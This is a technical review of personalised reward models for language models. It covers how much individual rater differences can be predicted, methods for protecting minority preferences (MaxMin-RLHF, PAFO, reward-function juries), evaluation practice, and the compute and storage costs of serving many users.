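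He and colleagues also compared predictions using a rater's own examples with predictions using other raters' examples, which most studies don't do. The rater's own examples worked better for 20 of the 21 helpfulness raters and 15 of the 21 harmlessness raters, and the advantage grew with the number of examples. If the examples contained no information about the individual rater, a result at least this one-sided would occur about once in 100,000 tries for helpfulness and about once in 25 for harmlessness.

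These raters clearly differed in stable ways, but some of the differences may be of little use to a reward model. Among people who did both tasks, how often they chose "neutral" in one had a correlation of 0.73 with how often they chose it in the other. A rater's past judgements can show how large a difference between answers they need before stating a preference. Knowing this helps predict neutral verdicts, but not which answer the rater would rank first. Reporting the own-against-other comparison only for pairs on which the rater stated a preference would show how much of the advantage remains.

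Two other findings support this. Every method that Cai and colleagues tested with different numbers of labels became more accurate on unseen users as the number of labels increased. For methods that fit a new user's weights from scratch, much of the gain could come from relearning what nearly everybody likes. Meta Reward Modeling starts from weights shared across users, so its improvement is better evidence that the method is learning individual preferences. Ryan and colleagues found that each extra past choice raised their AI judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena by about 0.8 points. However, the high end of that trend includes only people with long histories, who may be easier to predict for other reasons.

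Singh and colleagues' 82.8% is still the largest claim for personalisation on PRISM, and no method in Cai and colleagues' comparison came within 17 points of it. Given what happened with LoRe, a result so far above the others needs the random-label test and a comparison with another user's history before anyone relies on it.

### Why the personal part adds so little

A shortage of labels is the obvious explanation for the PRISM result, since half the participants made 19 comparisons or fewer. It is less convincing for Community Alignment, where predictions did not improve even for the users with the most data. However, the number of pairs overstates how much information these users gave, because each choice produces three pairs. A user with 225 pairs made only about 75 choices, and about 45 of those are left for training after setting aside the validation and test sets. That should be enough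 to find a strong preference but perhaps not several weak ones.

Noisy choices also make individual differences harder to find. In the two-year follow-up, Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ratings of the four models with their ranking of the same models, given a few moments apart. The favourite matched in 68.8% of cases. Over all pairs of models, the two orders agreed about 79% of the time, assuming few tied ratings. Participants judged whole conversations, so the 79% is only a rough guide to how consistently people choose between single answers. The best reward models in Cai and colleagues' comparison predict about 65% of PRISM choices. Noise probably accounts for some of their errors, but they still seem to have room for improvement.

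The embeddings may be a bigger obstacle. Eldagla and colleagues used a frozen backbone trained on pooled preferences, and its embeddings may leave out traits on which people differ. Their planted-signal test can't rule this out, because they inserted the signal directly into the embeddings. The positive results are consistent with this explanation, since Kirk and colleagues trained the whole chat model along with the personal embeddings, and He and colleagues' language models read the text directly. But neither study compared a frozen backbone with a trained one on the same people, so the role of the embeddings remains a conjecture.

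It is also possible that people in these datasets mostly like the same answers. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The direction fitted to one half predicted the other half's choices to within 0.2 points of the other half's own direction. This shows that the shared preferences are stable, but two large random groups would have similar averages even if their members differed greatly.

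Individual differences could also be real but affect only a few requests. If personal weights raised accuracy from 50% to 60% on 5% of pairs, overall accuracy would rise by half a percentage point, about the smallest gain the Community Alignment test could detect. Ryan and colleagues' benchmark concentrates on pairs that AI judges disagree on, and the personal methods did no better there. However, these may not be the pairs that people disagree on.

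What stands out is that the two least tested explanations, poor embeddings and a lack of stable differences, call for opposite responses. If the embeddings are at fault, a developer should train the backbone on data with rater IDs. If people don't differ much, that money would be wasted. Community Alignment's shared prompts offer a way to tell them apart without using embeddings at all:

1. Take pairs of annotators who judged many of the same prompts, and divide those prompts into two halves.
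2. In each half, measure how often the two annotators chose the same answer, compared with how often any two people did on those prompts.
3. Check whether pairs who agreed unusually often in one half also did so in the other.

If agreement between people on some prompts carries over to others, people have stable differences that a better model could learn, and the per-user part failed because of the embeddings or the fitting. If it doesn't carry over, and there are enough shared prompts to detect such differences, a larger backbone is unlikely to help, and the developer would do better to spend the money on improving the shared score.

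## Keeping minority preferences from being averaged away

Tests of personal weights usually measure average accuracy, which can stay high even when the model is always wrong about a small group's preferences. Suppose 90% of users always prefer the shorter of two answers and 10% always prefer the longer one. A model with one shared direction ranks the shorter answer first for everyone, so its accuracy averaged over users is 90%, even though it is wrong every time for the minority.

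A minority here is any group with a less common preference, and most people belong to at least one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that the same person can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. If ten unrelated preferences each split 90/10, 65% of people are in the minority on at least one.

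### Recognising a minority user

Before a new user has labelled anything, the odds are nine to one that they prefer short answers. Suppose each label matches the user's real preference 70% of the time. A choice of the long answer is then 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely from a minority user as from a majority user. If the user has chosen the long answer d more times than the short one, the odds that they belong to the minority are

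(1/9) × (7/3)^d.

The minority reading becomes the likelier one only once a new user has given three more minority-side than majority-side answers. Its probability is 38% when this difference, d, is 2 and 59% when d is 3. Each answer from a minority user raises d by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so reaching 3 takes 7.5 answers on average. Majority users get the right ranking from the start.

| Labels from each user | Right for majority users | Right for minority users | Average |
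|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 5 | 97% | 53% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 99% | 65% | 95.5% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 89% | 98.4% |

Five labels raise accuracy for the minority from 0% to 53%, but raise average accuracy by only 2.5 points. A real test would show smaller gains because the held-out labels are also only 70% correct. Measured accuracy would rise from 30% to 51% for the minority, but only from 66% to 67% on average, which is about as small as the gains from personal models on PRISM.

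The system could instead start by treating both preferences as equally likely. After five labels it would be right for 84% of each group, which is below the 90% average it gets by ignoring the labels. Starting from each preference's share of the population gives the best average accuracy, but the system then needs more labels to recognise minority users. Gârbacea describes personalisation as helping minorities without harming the majority. With noisy labels it does harm the majority slightly, since after five labels a system that starts from the population shares mistakes 3% of majority users for minority users.

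### How cheap models shift error onto small groups

Penalizing a user's weights for their distance from the population average favours the majority, as the nine-to-one starting odds do. If the 90% of users who prefer short answers have a weight of +1 and the 10% who prefer long answers have a weight of −1, the average is 0.8. The squared distance from that average is 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority, so the penalty is 81 times as large for a minority user as for a majority user, even when both users' weights fit their preferences perfectly.

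*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports the same problem in federated training, where users' devices train the model locally and keep the raw data. When groups were equal in size, the shared model started at chance, but a few local steps made it more accurate than a central model trained on the user's own group. When groups were unequal, the shared model started out favoring the majority's preferences, and a few local steps were not enough to correct this for minority users. The proposed remedy, FedGD, estimates the groups during training and adjusts how users are sampled to offset differences in group size. In the example, sampling the groups equally would move the starting weight from 0.8 to 0. A system can still use the ordinary population weights for people who have given no labels.

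A small rank also favours large groups, because training uses the few available functions where they reduce the total loss most. If a share p of users differ from everyone else by d on some trait, the variance across users is p(1 − p)d². With d = 1, this is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0099 for a 1% group. The 1% group would need a difference about five times as large to match the even split's variance and compete for a function. Choosing K by average accuracy has the same bias, since fixing every error for 1% of users raises the average by at most one percentage point.

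Weighting users by how many labels they give favours the most active ones. If 10% of users are in a minority that gives 5 labels each, and the rest give 20 each, the minority supplies only 2.7% of the labels. Dividing each user's loss by their number of labels, as Bose and colleagues do, restores the minority's influence to 10%. Giving both groups equal influence requires weighting by group, so developers must know or estimate which group each user belongs to.

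### Personal models still favour common preferences

*PAFO* measured the gap between groups on two datasets with simulated imbalance. On PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support from others. On DSP, two preference types cover 60% and 25% of users, and three minority types cover 5% each.

| Model | PersonalLLM, majority | PersonalLLM, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, minority |
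|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reward baseline | 87.9% | 56.7% | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| VPL | 86.7% | 50.3% | 77.2% | 30.9% |
| GPO | 88.8% | 34.0% | 78.2% | 33.7% |
| Learned user embeddings | 89.3% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| User embeddings, minority pairs weighted up | 90.1% | 73.3% | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| Further training on minority pairs only | 74.5% | 86.7% | 49.4% | 82.7% |
| PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 74.5% |

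VPL and GPO both receive information about the user, but for the minority they perform barely better than the baseline on DSP and worse than it on PersonalLLM. Further training on minority pairs improves results for the minority but worsens them for the majority.

PAFO first trains a model on everyone's preferences, then fine-tunes a copy for each minority group. It then trains one final model on each preference pair, using both the recorded choice and the score difference given by the specialist model for that user's group. Developers need group labels only during training, and they need one fine-tuning run per group plus one for the final model.

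User embeddings account for 38 points of PAFO's 43-point advantage over the baseline on the DSP minority. Just giving minority pairs more weight comes within two points of PAFO on both the DSP and PersonalLLM minorities, but it lowers the DSP majority's score by two points. The PersonalLLM minority has only 15 users, so PAFO's small lead there could be due to chance. For a developer who knows the groups, reweighting is a reasonable first thing to try.

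### Giving more weight to users with high loss

When the groups are unknown, a user's loss can serve as a clue. Cai and colleagues include this in the outer step of Meta Reward Modeling, where they replace user i's loss L_i with

σ( (L_i − τ) / γ ) · L_i.

Here τ is a threshold taken from the losses in the current batch, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. The paper sets τ to the median loss and γ to 0.5.

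These settings have a mild effect. Suppose the shared model gives the short answer a 70% chance. The expected loss is 0.61 for a majority user, 0.95 for a minority user and 0.78 for a user who clicks at random. With τ = 0.61, their weights are 0.50, 0.66 and 0.58. The 10% minority's share of the total weight rises to about 13%. The user who clicks at random also gains influence, because a high loss can come from either unusual taste or unreliable labels.

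| PRISM accuracy | Seen, all users | Seen, worst 10% | Unseen, all users | Unseen, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the weighting | 64.8% | 37.9% | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without it | 64.5% | 37.5% | 64.5% | 37.2% |

For the worst-served tenth of users, the gains are 0.4 and 0.7 points, smaller than the variation between random splits, and accuracy stays well below chance either way. Concentrating on only the hardest tenth of each batch lowered overall accuracy and did not help the worst-served users. The weighting is worth trying because it needs almost no extra computation, but the evidence that it protects anyone is weak.

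The below-chance figures may reflect noise rather than a badly served minority. Participants had about six conversations each, half of them for testing, so each person's measured accuracy is very noisy. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test pairs, the worst-scoring tenth would still average 37% through bad luck. Cai and colleagues mention below-chance results only for PRISM, not for Reddit TLDR, where each labeller has nearly 1,900 test pairs.

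### Optimising for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed how quickly a single reward model stops reflecting a minority's preferences. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different tastes and varied their relative sizes.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
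| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage happens by 2:1, so even a group with a third of the users can fall below chance.

Their method has three steps:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each user to the one that makes that user's choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to its own users' choices, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
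3. Train the language model. At each update, find the group with the lowest expected reward and improve the answers for that group.

The third step aims for the language model π that maximises

min over groups u of E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

where π₀ is the original language model and the last term limits how far training moves away from it. The method costs one reward model per group, but users still share one language model.

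In a small test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. These preferences are compatible, so one review can satisfy both groups. When preferences conflict, as in the 90/10 example, a max-min rule without information about a user's group can do no better than giving each answer half the time, which satisfies 50% of each group.

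In the larger tests, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the original model's 54.5–60% of the time for every group. With a single reward model fitted to data with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the win rate for the minority was only 45–46%. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have used groups of equal size, and a single reward model fitted to equal groups reached 52–54% for the same minority users. Comparing the two methods on equal groups therefore gives a gap of two to eight points, and with 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The clustering found every user's group after four rounds, but those groups were also equal in size, so the result doesn't show whether it would find a 10% minority.

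Scores from different groups' reward models are not directly comparable, so the group with the lowest expected reward may not be the worst served. Developers can reduce this problem by measuring each group's gain over the original model's answers, though differences in scale remain.

### A few reward functions that split like the population

In Halpern and colleagues' method for matching the spread of opinion, the reward functions r_1 to r_k have weights α_1 to α_k that sum to one. For any two answers, p̂ is the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher, and p* is the share of people who prefer it. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

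average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε,

taken over prompts and pairs of answers.

A sampling argument shows why a small set can be enough. Suppose we pick k people at random and give each person's reward function a weight of 1/k. The expected squared error is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so some set of 25 functions has a squared error of at most 0.01. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

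A set of reward functions can meet an error target of 0.01 without representing a 10% minority at all. If 90% of people prefer one response in a pair, a single function that always predicts the majority's choice has an error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 on that pair.

A further theorem shows that developers can remove "outlier" functions, to keep out extreme views, with a limited loss of calibration. This could also remove the minority's function. If the 90/10 split is the only disagreement, that function disagrees with people nine times as often as the majority's, so a rule that removes every function with more than five times the lowest disagreement rate would remove it.

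The method builds the set of reward functions one at a time. It fits the first to the vote shares, fits each new one to the remaining error, and then readjusts all the weights. Each function requires one more fine-tuning run. On four datasets with several labels per pair, sets of two to four functions had a lower calibration error than the best possible function that always picks the majority's answer. The gains tapered off at around six functions.

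That comparison favours the set, because a Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 90% share as a probability. The advantage of separate functions is that each ranks answers from one consistent point of view. Tests on new answers showed that the functions rank them differently, but not that any function matches a real group, since many mixtures produce the same vote shares. Small panels also often miss small groups. With four raters per pair, as in one of the datasets, 66% of panels would include nobody from a 10% minority.

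A system can show the answers that several reward functions score highest, let the user choose a function, or pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight. The table compares random picking with the other approaches on the 90/10 question.

| Approach | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Pick in proportion to the weights | 90% | 10% | 82% |
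| Maximise the worst-off group's satisfaction | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Personalise after five labels | 97% | 53% | 92.5% |

Personalising gives the best average and also serves the minority better than either compromise. The compromises make sense for users who have given no labels.

### Avoiding answers that some people dislike

Fang and colleagues' variance-aware model predicts a mean score r and a standard deviation s for each answer. The chance that the first of two answers wins is

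Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two quality labels determine r and s. Suppose 84% of judgements put an answer above a low threshold of 0, and 16% put it above a high threshold of 1. The mean is then 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.5. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 2.

Best-of-N can then rank answers by a low quantile of the score instead of the mean. At the 10th percentile, the first answer scores −0.1 and the second −2.0, so the system avoids the second, which some people strongly dislike. It also avoids answers that a minority loves and others dislike, so this method protects people from bad answers but doesn't help a minority get the answers it wants.

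With a 3-billion-parameter backbone trained on one multi-rater dataset, a version of the method scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. But its quality labels came from a strong AI judge, and RewardBench tests pairs with an agreed better answer, so the gain may reflect the judge's general knowledge of quality. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Low quantiles improved best-of-N results, but a single reward model judged those results, so they cannot show whether minorities were better served. The method needs only one more linear head, and halving the quality labels made little difference.

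### Reducing the weight of labels that clash with a global model

Some minority labels are mistakes, and a small group has few other labels to outvote them. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, use an existing "global" reward model to decide how far to trust each label. They train one reward model per country on PRISM data. A filter removes pairs on which the global model clearly agrees with the country's label, since these teach little about the country. The loss on each remaining pair is multiplied by

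min( exp( (global score of chosen − global score of rejected) / β ), 1 ).

With β = 1, a label has full weight if the global model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. If it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the weight falls to 0.37, and if the gap is 3 points, the weight falls to 0.05.

They argue that a small disagreement suggests a subtle cultural difference, while a label that contradicts a strong consensus is more likely to be an error. The most divergent examples include crude language and an answer that ends in stray program code. But a participant may really have preferred another of these examples, a blunt opinion about a political party.

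Averaging could hurt groups with firm, unusual preferences the most. If the global model reflects a 90/10 split, each minority label has a weight of 1/9. The table shows average accuracy across seven countries with a small backbone. The last column covers only pairs where the country's label contradicts the global model, so the global model scores zero there.

| Training on the country's labels | All pairs | Contradicting pairs |
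|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% |
| All labels, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Used alone, the weights lower accuracy both overall and on the contradicting pairs. Combined with the filter, they raise accuracy by 13 points on the contradicting pairs and slightly overall. Tuning for overall accuracy then loses nearly all of the 13-point gain. The filter selects useful pairs, since keeping the same number of pairs at random was 3.5 points worse.

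With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the best variant beat equal weighting by only 0.15 points. Some countries had little more than 20 participants, with 15% of them reserved for testing, so a country's result may depend on three or four people. Results for New Zealand were best with β = 4, at which conflicting labels keep most of their weight. This suggests that the stronger setting had suppressed real preferences. Oh and colleagues also warn that treating a country as one culture can hide minorities within it.

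When rater IDs are available, a rater's consistency is a better guide to their reliability than their agreement with the majority. A rater who rejects the popular kind of answer in nine of ten comparisons is probably not making random mistakes.

### Personal reward models as a jury

Sometimes one answer has to serve everybody, as when an AI system moderates a forum. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury of personal reward models for such decisions. Each juror is a list of user weights on shared reward functions. The jurors rank the candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. With six functions and 30 jurors, computing the jurors' scores takes 180 multiplications per candidate once the shared scores are available. Because the voting rule uses only rankings, a juror doesn't gain influence by scoring on a larger scale.

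Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-set weights on six moral concerns such as care, authority and purity. Weights fitted to 20 comparisons ranked 86–91% of answer pairs in the same order as the hand-set weights. The juries then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules.

Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but the mixed jury did so on only one of three questions. On gender equality, counting first choices selected the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda count, which awards points for every place in the ranking, selected the 20th-century favourite. The voting rule can therefore decide which group wins. With only two answers, all four rules amount to a majority vote, so a 10% minority still loses. But the jury provides a record of who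 lost, and an operator can respond by changing the seats or offering both answers.

As values change, developers can fit new jurors without retraining the functions. If a jury keeps members from the last ω rounds of recruitment, and the population moves by at most δ per round, Freedman proves that

distance between jury and population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2.

With δ = 0.02, the last term is 0.04 for five rounds and 0.10 for eleven. Keeping more rounds makes the jury more dated but gives small groups more members. New jurors can represent only preferences that the old functions capture. The experiment avoided this problem by giving the model the true six dimensions.

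### What to report

Developers should report accuracy by group alongside the average. They can define groups by recorded traits, such as country or language, or by choices that they keep out of the test. Zhang and colleagues similarly averaged P-GenRM's accuracy over clusters of users, so that small clusters counted as much as large ones. This average was 65.21%, compared with 65.32% over all samples. The small difference is reassuring about small clusters, but those clusters may not correspond to people who disagree with the majority.

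In a test with 200 users, a group that makes up 10% of the population has only 20 members. With ten choices from each member, the reward model's measured accuracy for that group has a standard error of at least 3 points. Developers can reduce this error by recruiting more test users from small groups, then weighting the results by population share when they calculate the overall average.

Measuring accuracy for the tenth of users whose preferences the reward model predicts worst can reveal poorly served groups that nobody thought to define. But if the same labels are used to select these users and to score them, their low accuracy will partly reflect chance. It is better to select them using half of each user's test labels and measure their accuracy on the other half. If their accuracy on the second half is close to the average for all users, the low scores were mostly noise.

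Accuracy on disputed pairs shows whether a model can do more than predict the popular choice. If "disputed" means that a user disagreed with the shared model, that model scores 0% by definition, while a coin toss scores 50%. Developers should instead select pairs on which other people's votes were split, which requires prompts that several people have judged, like those in Community Alignment. They should also report accuracy on all other pairs, since a change that helps on disputed pairs can make the model get easy ones wrong.

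## Choosing a model size and serving many users

Most of the cost of running a plural reward model comes from the backbone. An 8-billion-parameter backbone takes about eight times as much computation per token as a 1-billion-parameter backbone, while each extra user adds only a few stored numbers if everyone shares the backbone. Developers should therefore look for the smallest backbone that predicts preferences well enough before they plan for many users.

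### Larger reward models on personal preferences

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested reward models of several sizes on the same personal preferences. They started from LaMP-QA, where each question comes with a rubric of about five points that the person asking wanted the answer to cover. They built the benchmark in three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Flash writes an answer that follows the rubric. This is the chosen answer.
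2. The same model writes an answer that deliberately avoids the rubric's points. This is the rejected answer.
3. Human annotators rate both answers from 1 to 5, and the model rewrites any that they find faulty.

The finished benchmark has 2,830 pairs. For fit with the rubric, the chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected answers about 1.5. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, averaging 4.3 to 4.7 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers.

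In the main comparison, the reward models were given the question and the answers but nothing about the user. Each question belongs to only one user, so the benchmark has no pair on which two users disagree, and a model that scores each answer the same for every user could in principle rank every pair correctly. The results therefore measure how well a general sense of quality predicts what these users wanted.

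| Reward model | Parameters | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Skywork | 1 billion | 62.1% | 70.8% | 67.9% |
| Skywork | 3 billion | 60.9% | 70.4% | 69.2% |
| Skywork | 8 billion | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not published | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

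Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 75.94% on lifestyle questions, but it also wrote the answers. InternLM2 improves greatly from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters, then gets worse at 20 billion. Skywork's two smaller models average 66.9% and 66.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so most of the differences within the Skywork series could be due to chance.

A second set of results in the same paper is another reason not to rely on small differences. In a test with reworded answers, the paper reports average accuracy on the original answers as 59.5%, 68.0% and 59.7% for the three InternLM2 models and 67.2%, 65.8% and 62.0% for the three Skywork models. Some of these averages are about 6 points lower than in the main comparison. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model is the most accurate in its series in both sets, and accuracy doesn't rise steadily with size in either set.

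The researchers also trained their own reward models on Chatbot Arena choices. A single-reward baseline averaged 70.4% with a 3-billion-parameter backbone but only 59.2% with 8 billion parameters. Poddar and colleagues' variational method instead improved with the larger backbone, from 54.9% to 64.2%. These models had to transfer from one kind of data to another, so the results may partly reflect which training runs happened to transfer well.

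Information about the user affected accuracy much more than model size did. When Gemini 3 Flash received the real rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This is an upper limit, because the rubric had determined how the answers were written. In practice, a system has to infer the rubric from the user's past questions. Adding those questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate, but using a separate model trained to turn them into a rubric recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

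### Whether benchmark accuracy leads to better answers

Ma and colleagues then used six of the reward models to try to improve the answers of a half-billion-parameter language model, with both best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning. They used a 32-billion-parameter AI judge to check the resulting answers against each user's rubric.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rubric score, best-of-16 | Rubric score, reinforcement learning |
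|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |

The smallest InternLM2 model came last on the benchmark but second in both best-of-16 and reinforcement learning, almost level with the 7-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were 0.14 or less. With only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the claim that the first benchmark predicts real performance has little support.

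The reinforcement learning runs also had no penalty for drifting from the original language model. Without one, training can exploit a reward model's mistakes, which may explain why two of the six runs ended with worse answers than the original model's. To choose a size, a developer should run best-of-N with each candidate reward model on the service's own generator and have real users compare the results.

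### Small trained models and large judges

Chen and colleagues had already tried a very small model in the first version of PAL (2024). They trained a 594,000-parameter network on embeddings from a frozen 105-million-parameter sentence encoder. On Reddit TLDR, its accuracy was 59.7% for seen users and 59.5% for unseen users who had supplied no labels. An earlier method, which requires a fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model, was one to two points more accurate, at 61.7% and 60.7%. A typical experiment with the small network took less than two hours on a single consumer graphics card.

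Going from one prototype to five added less than half a point, so this result supports small models more than personalized ones. Both methods are also weak by later standards. The single-reward baseline in Cai and colleagues' comparison reached 68.1% on a different split of the same dataset, using embeddings from a pretrained reward model. Cheaper embeddings may therefore reduce accuracy more than the 2024 comparison suggests.

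More recent evidence comes from Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. Three raters compared personalised answers with generic ones, given facts about a real user, and marked their preference on a five-point scale. Reward models that the researchers trained on backbones of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer had a correlation of about 0.3 with the raters' average. Large AI judges did about as well or worse:

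| Judge | Correlation with the average human rating |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 |

The raters' correlation with one another was only 0.325, so a model's correlation of 0.3 is better than it looks. If the raters were equally reliable, a fourth person like them would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the three, and a model that captured everything the raters had in common would reach about 0.77. The best models are therefore not far behind one extra human rater, but they could still improve a lot. The raters were judging for somebody else, and people may be more consistent about answers to their own questions.

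Zhang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for small models on a narrower task, deciding which facts about a user should affect an answer. On this task, training on human labels helped more than using a larger model. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with about 125 million parameters, had an F1 score of 0.61 after this training, while the best of five large models scored 0.52 without training. F1 balances missed facts against wrongly selected ones. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.42 to 0.64.

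A sensible starting point is a backbone of 1 to 3 billion parameters already trained as a reward model. A backbone of 7 or 8 billion is worth the extra cost only if it does clearly better on held-out choices. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, moving from 2 to 7 billion added 0.7 to 2.3 points. None of the evidence here justifies going beyond 8 billion for a model that scores each answer directly.

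### Storage for a thousand users

Storing eight weights for each of 1,000 users takes 16 kB at two bytes per number. Storing a 4.2-million-parameter LoRA adapter for each user takes 8.4 GB, about half a million times as much. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a design between these extremes called TAP-PER. It personalises the language model that writes the answers, not a reward model, but it shows what resources a compact user representation needs in practice.

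TAP-PER puts a prefix of eight artificial tokens in front of the user's request. The prefix is the sum of two parts. The first is the user's own set of 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, trained on their history. A shared network computes the second for each request from stored embeddings of the user's past records, giving more weight to recent or relevant ones. A shared LoRA adapter helps the language model use the prefix.

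| What the system stores | 1,000 users | Shared by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Eight user weights each | 16 kB | 66 kB for the reward functions |
| TAP-PER, personal prefixes only | 66 MB | 410 MB |
| TAP-PER with 100 past records per user | 0.9 GB | 410 MB |
| TAP-PER with 1,000 past records per user | 8.3 GB | 410 MB |
| One LoRA adapter each | 8.4 GB | Nothing beyond the backbone |

The paper's headline 130-fold saving per user applies only to the personal prefix. With 1,000 past records per user, the stored embeddings take almost as much space as separate adapters. The shared part has about 205 million parameters, so with fewer than about 50 users, separate adapters have fewer trainable parameters in total.

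Plural reward models can have the same problem. A developer who keeps the embeddings of 30 labelled pairs per user for later refitting needs about 490 kB for each user, 30,000 times as much as eight weights take. It is cheaper to keep the text and recompute the embeddings when the shared reward functions change.

TAP-PER was both smaller and more accurate than separate adapters. When the model had to tag films as a particular user would, accuracy was 59.5% without personalisation, 67.9% with an adapter for each user and 75.1% with TAP-PER. TAP-PER's accuracy fell to 65.7% without the personal part of the prefix. These results are a good sign that the personal numbers matter, though Cao and colleagues do not report giving users a stranger's prefix, which would be a more direct test.

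Computing the prefix from 1,000 records takes about 1 millisecond, while writing a 32-token reply takes about a second. In a reward model, though, a prefix would change each answer's embedding, as a personal adapter does, so the model would have to embed each answer again for every user. A generator doesn't have this disadvantage, since it writes a separate reply for each user anyway.

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) reports a similar storage size of about 88 kB per user. The method stores facts, such as the name of a user's doctor, in a memory table that the model looks up using the most recent words in the text. It doesn't store preferences, and it requires a model pretrained with such a table. The abstract's figure of a memory footprint 33,000 times smaller than an adapter's comes from experiments that measure how much each method worsens predictions on unrelated text, not storage size.

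### Reusing the generator's hidden states

Best-of-N normally processes every answer twice, first in the generator as it writes the answer and then in the reward model's backbone, which starts again from the beginning of the finished text. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), who also worked on the benchmark, remove the second pass in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* by scoring the generator's hidden states, the internal numbers it uses to predict the next word.

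Their method has four steps:

1. A 7-billion-parameter generator receives the request together with some of the user's history, and writes 64 candidate answers.
2. The system takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the request, of the user's history and of each candidate. Each hidden state has 3,584 numbers.
3. A small neural network, the ranker, turns these three lists into a score. The standard version has 2.8 million parameters.
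4. The system returns the candidate with the highest score.

The researchers trained the ranker to predict which candidates overlap most with a reference text, so training it requires no preference labels. They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

The table shows the measured costs for 64 candidates on one workstation graphics card, an RTX A6000:

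| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Generate 64 short answers | 0.65 s |
| Generate 64 long answers | About 11 s |
| Score them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 1.7 to 3.9 s |
| Score them with the ranker, reusing the hidden states | 0.098 ms |
| Recompute the hidden states, if the system did not keep them | 0.13 s |

The ranker is about 24,000 times faster than the reward models, which take 2.4 seconds on average. However, the researchers' code doesn't yet save the hidden states during generation. It recomputes them in a separate pass, which raises the ranker's time to 2.1 ms per candidate and reduces the speedup to 18 times. Part of the gap also comes from the software, because the generator ran on vLLM, which is designed for fast serving, while the reward models ran on slower standard software.

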